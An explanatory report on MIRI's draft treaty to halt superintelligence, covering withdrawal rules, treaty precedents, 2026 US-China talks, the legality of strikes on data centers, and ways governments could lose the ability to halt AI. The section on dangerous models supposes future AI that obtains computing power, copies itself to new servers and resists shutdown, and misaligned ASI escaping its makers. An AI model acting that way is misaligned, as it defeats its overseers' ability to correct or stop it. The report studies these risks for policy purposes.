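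Taiwan would have no seat and would not formally be a member, although MIRI wants it to follow the treaty's rules. Article X requires the nation where a site is located to grant access for challenge inspections, but China and Taiwan would disagree about which nation that is for sites in Taiwan. China would also hold half the votes on whether to inspect Taiwan's chip factories, whereas it is one of 35 countries on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

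### Leaving the agreement

The treaty has no end date. Under Article XV, a country may leave if "extraordinary events" have put its "supreme interests" in danger, wording the draft shares with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the convention. During that year it must move its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. If the Netherlands left, ASML could not keep its advanced machines there. A country that has left can still face attack if it works on ASI.

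MIRI found no clear precedent for making a departing country surrender so much. It wants the rule because sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear program after that country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule might restrain a small country that depends on others for chips, but it would restrain the United States or China much less, because nobody could easily force either to hand over millions of chips. A superpower that wanted to race could also expel the inspectors without giving notice.

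MIRI describes stronger safeguards but leaves them out of the draft. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. They could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, or put important data centers in third countries that could seize them. These measures would have a better chance of working against a superpower, but they would also let one government cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis.

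### How far other treaties are a guide

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was in progress, Scher (2025) says the historical precedents show that governments have done somewhat similar things before, but not that an AI treaty would be routine.

| Precedent | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| START treaties | Rivals accepted numerical limits and let each other check them | Governments own nuclear weapons, while companies own most AI chips |
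| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors visit civilian sites in dozens of countries, and members keep the peaceful uses of the technology | The leading powers kept their weapons, whereas the United States and China would have to stop too |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Short-notice inspections and a timetable for complaints | Most people already regarded chemical weapons as abhorrent |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Governments banned a weapon before it came into general use | The ban does not stop anyone from inventing or testing one |

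START I is perhaps the most encouraging example. Each side had to give the other the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play the recordings. The two hostile governments shared this sensitive military information because each wanted the same assurance in return. But MIRI notes that the treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, while it imagines that its own proposed agreement might take effect within one or two.

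The record of inspections on demand is weaker. No country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the procedure that MIRI copied is largely untested. MIRI also cites North Korea, where the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection after receiving foreign intelligence. North Korea refused to let inspectors into the sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

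Trust can also fail after years of successful inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was meant to last indefinitely. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

Scher adds that AI becomes more useful as it becomes more dangerous, whereas the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear. The money at stake is also much greater than in the Montreal Protocol. He puts the market for the chemicals it banned at about $10 billion, and the stock market value of NVIDIA alone at $4 trillion. The figures are not directly comparable, and he guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. But a misaligned ASI would kill its makers along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, and this difference favours an AI treaty.

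### Why MIRI thinks leaders could agree

MIRI says neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. It expects this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. Fear of mass unemployment might also persuade leaders who doubt that AI will escape control.

MIRI thinks nearly every other country would follow once the United States and China had agreed. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and the coalition could also impose sanctions on them and offer security to its members. These are substantial incentives for countries that buy their chips abroad, but they do less to explain why the United States would give up its technological lead, a loss that MIRI lists among the drawbacks of its plan.

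The 10% argument also creates a problem that MIRI does not address. In its notes on inspections, MIRI calls a race to ASI "lose-lose" and describes the incentive to cheat as illusory. Both claims would hold if ASI were almost certain to kill its makers, but a leader who put the risk at 10% would see a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, perhaps with a decisive advantage over every rival. Such a leader might sign the treaty and still be tempted to break it, and would expect the other side to be tempted too. The lower leaders think the risk is, the better the verification has to be, and the draft treaty's verification is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most.

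### The six stages

Because the political will is missing, MIRI outlines a gradual route in Appendix C of its report. MIRI calls this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They also start tracking chips and studying verification.
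2. Officials set up secure communication channels. Each year the two countries confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and the locations and capacities of their data centers. They also give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of monitoring chip use.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
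6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

Small steps are easier to agree on, and each could build trust for the next. But this approach has no timetable, and MIRI warns that delay will make a halt harder to enforce. The nuclear precedent suggests that progress could be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, first limited their strategic weapons in 1972, and accepted intrusive inspections of missile sites only in 1987.

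### What the two governments did in 2026

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two measures that resemble the early stages of MIRI's proposed agreement. The two governments set up a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. MIRI had recommended AI hotlines between the two countries ten months earlier. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI".

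Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration now calls all AI superintelligence. This would complicate negotiating MIRI's draft, which bans superintelligence but lets people keep using chatbots. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi later discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically.

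Neither measure slowed AI development. The day after the September announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls and an outside auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and gives China no way to check what American companies are doing.

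Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue narrowly, as a way to prevent misunderstandings, and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. This goes further than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which concerned AI control over nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

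The table compares the early steps of MIRI's route with what the two governments had announced by late November.

| Step | Stage | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration by the leaders | 1 | A spoken understanding on military AI |
| Promise not to start AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | 1 | Not among the reported results |
| Secure communication channel | 2 | Agreement in September on a channel for AI incidents |
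| Yearly disclosures about AI systems and data centers | 2 | Plans to compare testing methods only |
| Notice of large training runs | 2 | Not among the reported results |
| Talks on limits and tests of chip monitoring | 3 | Not among the reported results |

The American government also said plainly that it meant to keep racing. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He sounded more flexible afterwards, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins." Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

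These statements support the view of the reader of MIRI's earlier agenda who thought most states fear a rival's advanced AI more than misaligned AI. If a government believes the winner of an AI race gains everything, a stronger warning about AI's power may make it race harder. To accept a halt, it would also have to believe that its own scientists could lose control of the AI they build.

Xi spoke more favourably about cooperation. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July he had said that no single country should develop AI alone, but he also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their abilities. MIRI's draft would give China an equal say over the world's AI,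 which fits his call for a larger Chinese role. But it would also stop Chinese companies from training and releasing more powerful open models, and nothing in these remarks suggests he would accept that.

US chip policy moved away from what the treaty would require. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. If the administration regards China's chip shortage as an American advantage, it has little reason to reopen sales, as MIRI's draft would require, unless it comes to fear American AI projects as well as Chinese ones.

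## Sanctions, sabotage and military force

If inspections, export controls and diplomacy all failed, MIRI's draft treaty would let a member country attack another country's AI data centers. Article XII calls such measures Protective Actions. A member may take them against any state, company or group that is developing ASI, including states that have left the treaty or never joined it.

### What Article XII allows

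To act, a member needs "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards ASI in breach of the treaty's rules, or is about to start. The draft doesn't define credible evidence, and each member judges for itself whether it has any. The Executive Council reviews each action, but members don't need its approval first. MIRI set short deadlines for complaints in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. It accepts that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

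Force is supposed to be the last resort under the proposed treaty. Members first try trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a member may sabotage a banned AI project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or use military force to disable or destroy its hardware and buildings. MIRI's governance team would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. Researchers who moved to such a country to do banned work would risk arrest.

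A member may skip the milder steps in an emergency or when time is short. This exception could easily become the norm, because sanctions can take years to change a government's mind, while a banned training run might take only days. Sanctions would be most useful earlier, while a country was still collecting chips.

The draft puts several limits on an attack:

- It must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at preventing ASI.
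- The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements."
- The attacker may not use it to take territory or resources, overthrow a government or pursue wider military aims.
- The attacker must publish a statement as soon as security permits. The statement explains the purpose, identifies the targets and sets out when the attack will end.
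- The attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.

If the council finds that an attack broke these rules, it can punish the attacker as it would any other violator. But the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, so the review would restrain smaller members more than the two countries best able to carry out an attack.

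Members also agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. Countries outside the treaty make no such promise. The draft makes no exception for a member that is attacked. Taken literally, if China were a member and the United States bombed a data center there, China would already have promised not to retaliate, though it would presumably argue that the attack was not measured.

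The evidence needed to justify an attack may also be too easy to find, because any unauthorised run above the training limits counts as an attempt to build ASI. Bombing a data center over one such run would hardly be proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

### The dispute over airstrikes

Article XII puts into treaty language Yudkowsky's call, in a 2023 TIME article, for governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Vice wrote that he considered nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI, and objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his policy might cause. Vice's summary was blunt but had some basis in the article. Although Yudkowsky had not proposed nuclear strikes, he had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

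Other critics accused him of calling for violence. He replied the day after publication that every law depends on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that an effective treaty might likewise require sanctions that starve families, or even a war. He thought it more honest to say this openly, so that opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth these harms.

Yudkowsky returned to the accusation in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. He defends state force because people can learn the rules and avoid punishment, which they can't do with individuals who decide for themselves whom to attack. He also argues that private violence could not stop AI, since other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would do the work. In his view, a ban has to apply everywhere, and only governments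 can arrange that. He calls "bombing datacenters" a fabricated quotation, because he had described states defending an established ban against a violator.

One commenter replied that states can be arbitrary too, and that unofficial groups sometimes defend the law against them, as the English Parliament did against Charles I. This weakens Yudkowsky's distinction between predictable and chaotic force, but not his practical argument. An attack on one company would leave the rest of the industry running whether or not the attacker had a just cause.

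Yudkowsky's clarification that he meant force by governments answers the charge that his 2023 article encouraged private violence, but it doesn't show that governments would be entitled to attack. A stronger objection is that countries normally enforce a treaty against those that signed it, whereas he wanted to bomb data centers in countries that had refused to sign. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not attack India, Pakistan or Israel for building nuclear weapons outside it. A defender of the article replied that governments might well use force against an outsider that openly made biological weapons, and that smaller countries would probably shut down a forbidden data center before anyone had to strike it.

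### Whether an attack would be legal

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs." MIRI bases Article XII on this right and says the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act before ASI exists.

Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, describes three views of self-defence, according to Middle East Eye. The narrowest allows a state to use force only after an attack has occurred. The middle view also allows force to stop an imminent attack. The widest allows force against a more distant threat, particularly one the state believes endangers its existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers consider the widest view "legally untenable."

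Article XII seems to need the widest view of self-defence. Its test is whether somebody is about to start developing ASI, rather than about to attack. The developer may not want to hurt anyone, since MIRI's main fear is that the makers of an ASI will lose control of it. Calling such development an armed attack would stretch the term considerably.

Lawyers had a similar argument in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities and the United States joined in nine days later. Milanovic thought Israel's attack was almost certainly illegal. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) takes the same view. This analysis, from the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at the US military academy, rejects self-defence as a justification but considers whether stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction might justify force in some other way, or at least reduce the attackers'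 responsibility. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reaches the same verdict on the American strikes, because Iran had not attacked the United States.

Defenders of the strikes argued that Israel and Iran were already in conflict, and that waiting for an Iranian attack could be catastrophic. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell replied, in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, that the two countries were not exchanging organised fire when Israel struck. MIRI could seldom claim that a conflict was already under way, but it could use the argument about waiting. The stakes would be higher in its case, because nobody may be able to respond once an ASI exists.

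Governments were more lenient than most of these lawyers. Just Security reports that the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably attack an outsider without legal penalties, since both could veto any Security Council action against them, but this would not make the attack lawful. International law scholars warned in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog that claims of preventive self-defence were eroding the basic rules on the use of force.

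A new treaty could not remove the legal problem by itself. Treaties generally bind only the states that accept them, and Article 103 of the UN Charter puts a state's duties under the Charter above those in any other agreement. Members could promise not to punish one another for bombing a non-member, but the non-member would still have the right not to be bombed. An announced policy of attacking non-members might also be unlawful before anyone carried it out, because the Charter bans threats of force.

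The target might also be a company its own government could not control. Some states claim a right to attack armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, Terranova (2023) calls this claim controversial, and even its supporters apply it to groups that have already carried out an armed attack.

Sabotage would be easier to defend legally. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which considers operations against China's AI data, concludes that most cyberattacks would not legally count as a use of force, although other rules would still apply. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack on Iran did count as one, but no state has formally claimed so.

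The soundest legal basis for using force would be a Security Council resolution, which could authorise it against any country. The United States and China would need Britain, France and Russia not to veto the resolution. Article XII makes an appeal to the council one of the steps before force, but a member may still use force if the appeal fails. Requiring the council's approval would remove most of the legal objections, but Russia could then veto action against a Russian ASI project, and MIRI wants to be able to stop an ASI project anywhere.

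### Making threats that others believe

MIRI prefers to state the possibility of force openly, though other arms agreements often leave it unspoken, because it thinks clear threats deter people better and written rules make abuse less likely. Yudkowsky adds that wars often begin when one government misjudges what another will fight for. He cites a theory that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness, and thinks Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

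Yudkowsky uses the example of North Korea, which is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, he says, the United States and China should tell it plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for its own leaders, but he would accept the risk.

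Article XII is less clear than this argument requires. It says members "may" act but doesn't commit them to attack, and it doesn't specify which violations would lead to which responses. A government that read it would learn only that a strike was possible, which it could have guessed. To send the message Yudkowsky wants, the United States and China would need to state jointly what they would destroy and when.

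They would also have to make a nuclear-armed state believe their threat. In his criticism of deterrence by sabotage, Abecassis argued that states lack a clear red line that would trigger a response. The draft treaty sets one by limiting chips and computation, but far below the point at which MIRI expects AI to become dangerous. The first training run above the limit would probably be harmless, and few leaders would risk nuclear war to stop it. A rival could therefore break the limits a little at a time. As its project grew, the threat would become more believable, but less time would be left to carry it out.

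The right decision would also depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose leaders believed that a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that bombing it had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed two billion people. With these invented figures, the expected death toll would be 80 million from the project and 100 million from the attack. If the chance of extinction were 2%, attacking would have the lower expected toll, assuming it worked. Yudkowsky finds the choice easier because he thinks ASI would almost certainly kill everyone. Leaders who were less sure might hesitate, and a rival that knew this might risk continuing its project.

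The threat of attack might speed up a forbidden project. MIRI's governance team warns that a state may rush if it thinks it can build ASI before others can stop it. Treaty members that have their own chips and doubt that an attack would succeed might then join the race.

### Mistakes and civilian harm

An attacker could misread the evidence, since a secret training site may be hard to tell from an ordinary data center. It could also exaggerate the danger to justify an attack it wanted for other reasons. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons of mass destruction, then found no stockpiles. Article XII would require the United States to publish its reasons, but the United States gave public reasons for invading Iraq too. The ban on conquest and regime change is a more useful safeguard because other governments could see whether the attacker had broken it.

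Even an accurate strike could harm people far from the building. Banks in the United Arab Emirates reported outages after attacks on Amazon's data centers there in 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). It compares them with a 2021 fire at a French data center that took more than 3.6 million webpages offline. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament institute (UNIDIR), raises the danger to engineers who work in data centers. A secret cluster used only for training might have few outside customers, so destroying it would disrupt fewer services. Striking one of the treaty's large declared sites would do much more damage, because many organisations would have to keep their chips there.

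### A coalition against a common enemy

MIRI also compares its plan to a wartime alliance. *The Coalition* (2025) lists rivals that fought together against a more urgent threat. Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. More recently, the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq. MIRI expects that the United States and China would cooperate in the same way if they feared ASI as much as earlier governments feared the Nazis.

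These alliances set out to defeat an enemy, unlike NATO, which tries to deter attacks on its members. MIRI says deterrence cannot be enough against ASI, because some powerful people will always believe they can win the race safely. Governments would have to make it impossible for them to build ASI by unsafe methods. However, MIRI's notes on Article XII call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement." The two statements are compatible only if control of the chip supply stops most of the people whom threats don't deter. If it doesn't, members will have to use force more often than "last resort" implies.

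The comparison with the Second World War helps explain why rivals might cooperate and accept large costs. MIRI notes that the war took more than 40% of US GDP at its peak, though it expects a halt to cost far less. It admits that ASI is a less obvious threat than an invading army and does not come from a hostile state outside the coalition. Some of the coalition members' own companies would be among those trying to build it.

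The alliances in MIRI's list also broke up quickly. The longest, between the Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years, and most lasted five or fewer. MIRI's halt might have to last for decades, and if the coalition succeeded, its members would have no visible enemy to keep them together during that time.

### What force and sanctions have achieved

MIRI cites several cases that show countries already act against dangerous weapons programs, but most of the attacks delayed a program without ending it.

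The campaign against Iran is the longest. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet. In 2015 it accepted limits on its program in return for relief from most sanctions, which suggests that economic pressure can work when a government has something to gain by giving in. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

*America's Airstrikes on Iran*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, credited Israel with damaging or destroying Iran's air defences and above-ground enrichment plants during the June 2025 strikes. In July, the Pentagon estimated that the bombing had set the nuclear program back by one to two years. The strikes also made it harder to find out what was left, because Iran suspended cooperation that month with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium.

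Something similar had happened in Iraq, where UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of the country's most dangerous weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. This worked better than many governments realised. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return until 2002. The resulting uncertainty about Iraq's weapons helped make the case for the 2003 invasion. If a treaty depends on inspectors, an attack could likewise deprive the coalition of its best source of information.

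Yudkowsky prefers an earlier example, Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Historians disagree about this, since Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work after the strike.

North Korea is the least encouraging case. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and built more despite heavy sanctions, and no country bombed its weapons program. Yudkowsky wants governments to threaten North Korea over a data center, but those governments have already chosen to tolerate its nuclear weapons.

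An attack on AI hardware might have a more lasting effect than an attack on Iran's nuclear program. Iran could make new centrifuges, but a country cut off from the world's few advanced chip factories would struggle to replace thousands of AI chips. But the country's researchers could keep copies of their models and methods elsewhere, and a strike on one data center would not reach chips hidden in another. The coalition would have to keep finding and destroying new sites for as long as the country kept trying and the halt continued.

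## How governments could lose the ability to halt

Attacking a data center destroys chips but not published training methods or models that thousands of people have downloaded. In *The Closing Window*, a June 2026 paper, Barnett looks for developments that could leave governments unable to stop AI even if they all wanted to. He assumes they would use the rules in MIRI's draft treaty. Governments that only wanted to slow AI down, or to require certain safety methods, would need much the same monitoring and could lose it in the same ways.

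### Fifteen pathways

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Owners defeating the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and longer inference | Distributed training; failure of the research restrictions | None |
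| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate on its own | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Governments may cause some of the hardware problems themselves. A state that expects a ban could stockpile chips, and many states will want to leave the chips in their military data centers off any register. Tracking new chips would become much harder if somebody found a way to make them without enormous factories, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

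The political obstacles could grow as AI becomes more useful. Armies and businesses that depend on AI will notice what they would lose by stopping more than the danger of continuing, and people may become attached to AI companions or hope for new medicines. Job losses could instead turn the public in favor of a halt. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own persuasive models. However, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It argued that one company pausing alone would only change who leads. A company risks little by endorsing a mechanism that doesn't exist yet, but the endorsement would make it harder to oppose one later.

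Barnett's own table also shows which pathways cause or worsen others. Eight of them can lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, including all three hardware failures. Once somebody has developed such a model, it may be released. One chain in the table starts with a fairly technical problem:

1. Owners find ways to defeat chip monitoring, so rival states stop trusting it.
2. The states refuse international inspection.
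3. Without inspection, the ban on AI research fails.
4. Researchers find better training methods.
5. Somebody uses the methods to train a dangerous model on a small number of chips.

Barnett rates the first two steps as reversible and the last two as almost impossible to reverse, so governments could lose the option to halt by waiting too long to fix an early problem. He gives no probabilities, so the table doesn't show which chain is most likely.

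### Why a dangerous model changes the problem

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help build another that could. A model also counts if somebody could modify it to do either. The definition therefore covers systems that are harmless in themselves but good at AI research.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size could fit on a cluster too small to require declaration under the draft treaty. At 16 chips per copy, a training cluster of 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies. If the model could do AI research, those copies might find better training methods without breaking a limit on training.

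Once a company has trained a dangerous model, ordering its deletion would not solve the problem, because other governments could not verify that every copy was gone. If the US government gave an American company such an order, China couldn't know whether a copy had survived, even if the company had deleted them all. Ordinary training spreads copies of the model over many chips and saves many versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, somebody might reconstruct the model from physical traces of the chips' work, such as their power use. The company could do this much more easily than an outsider, because it has the chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

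He thinks governments would at least have to monitor everything the developer ran and watch for attempts to smuggle the model out. This might still fail, because somebody could have taken a copy before the surveillance began.

Inspectors could police inference by looking for forbidden uses, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only approved models. Researchers have made some progress on the second method. A 2026 paper by Naci Cankaya, which MIRI summarises, shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know how the owner arranged the hardware and software. Inspectors could then check declared work more strictly by re-running it, but only at sites they know about. To contain a model that runs on a few chips, governments would have to find and monitor clusters that small, which are the hardest to find.

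Releasing a model would make a halt even harder. If a developer had shared a model with only a small group, the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, but they could hardly prove that they had. Some future models may also be able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown. Such a model would not necessarily be dangerous, but a dangerous one could be extraordinarily hard to shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which explores extreme measures such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet. He thinks even these might fail, in part because some data centers are shielded against the pulses.

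### Training on many small clusters

The chips that train a large model don't have to be in one place, because newer methods let groups of them combine their results over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this. In distributed training one project uses several clusters, while decentralised training relies on contributions from a community. Both are hard to detect and shut down, but a decentralised run may also have no single owner whom a government could order to stop.

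Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated distributed training runs for MIRI. In the simulation, a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training while keeping each cluster below the size at which MIRI's draft would require owners to declare it. MIRI's proposed ban has the lowest limit, so it was the cheapest to break, requiring less than $2 million of hardware. Exceeding the limit in California's law would cost billions of dollars.

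These results are extrapolations. The one for MIRI's ban is fairly short, since the largest published run of this kind used about half the computation that the draft forbids, but the higher limits are much further from anything researchers have tried. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good data and can stay hidden for up to two years, though Rahman finds that six months would be enough to pass the limits.

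MIRI responded by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to the treaty's definition of a covered cluster, which already limited speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which makes them suitable for distributed training. Under the old definition, an owner caught with one small cluster could have denied that it belonged to a forbidden network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites, which means more technicians who might report the project.

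The post says the memory limit "closes the distributed training loophole", which seems too strong. Rahman's paper, published a month later, says only that the limit raises the cost considerably, and also relies on chip registers, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work. Barnett suggests that internet providers might also look for suspicious traffic, but Rahman expects a competent developer to evade detection this way. The chip register is probably the most useful measure, because distributed training wastes computing power and so needs more chips in total.

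*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more basic objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all such computing, which he calls unrealistic at best. His objection holds against a plan to monitor networks. It is weaker against a plan to count specialised chips, because only a handful of factories make them, but it would become much stronger if ordinary computers were enough to train dangerous models.

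Rahman's simulation assumes that training methods would still improve by 50% a year during the halt, although MIRI intends the treaty to stop that progress completely. Rahman made this assumption after corresponding with its drafters. At that rate, after ten years, developers could achieve the same results with about 1/58 of the computation. A training run at MIRI's limit would then match one that used nearly 6×10^25 FLOP today, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. In a halt that lasted decades, governments would have to keep lowering the limits even if the research ban worked fairly well.

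### Open models

In its draft, MIRI tries only to prevent large modifications to open models that people can already download. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model implies a stricter test for new releases, in which governments would have to assess both what a model can do at release and what somebody could turn it into.

Open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the top closed model led open models by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The wider gap gives governments slightly more time between the first dangerous closed model and an open equivalent. But the gap in general performance is weak evidence of the gap in particular skills, such as hacking or AI research, which matter more here.

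Open models also do not have to run on a single cluster. *Beyond Training* describes networks such as Petals that split a single request among many machines, which may be in different countries and belong to strangers. A national licence for running AI has little effect when each machine does only a fragment of the work. For these cases, *Beyond Training* relies instead on controls over the chips themselves, the least developed part of the monitoring system.

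### Whether existing models are still safe to run

MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models because MIRI assumed that the frontier models of August 2025 were not dangerous enough to need control. In June 2026, Barnett still said existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous. Evidence from that summer and autumn makes the assumption harder to defend.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can discover unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical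 rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model within days, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

OpenAI made the rating itself, under its own rules, although it promised to have government agencies and independent groups test the model before release. A model that can break into well-protected systems comes closer to Barnett's first test, the ability to cause a catastrophe directly, than anything MIRI had in mind in August 2025. But such a model is not an ASI, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much damage it could do.

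The second test is whether a model substantially helps to build more dangerous ones. Here most of the evidence comes from Anthropic:

- In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
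- Its August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites public tests. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly the highest possible scores fifteen months later.

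The first two are self-reported, and nobody outside the company can easily check them. Anthropic acknowledges that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders have to rely on the companies for the most important evidence.

The 26% figure is compatible with the pace not having doubled. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The pace could therefore rise quickly if AI took over the reviewing too.

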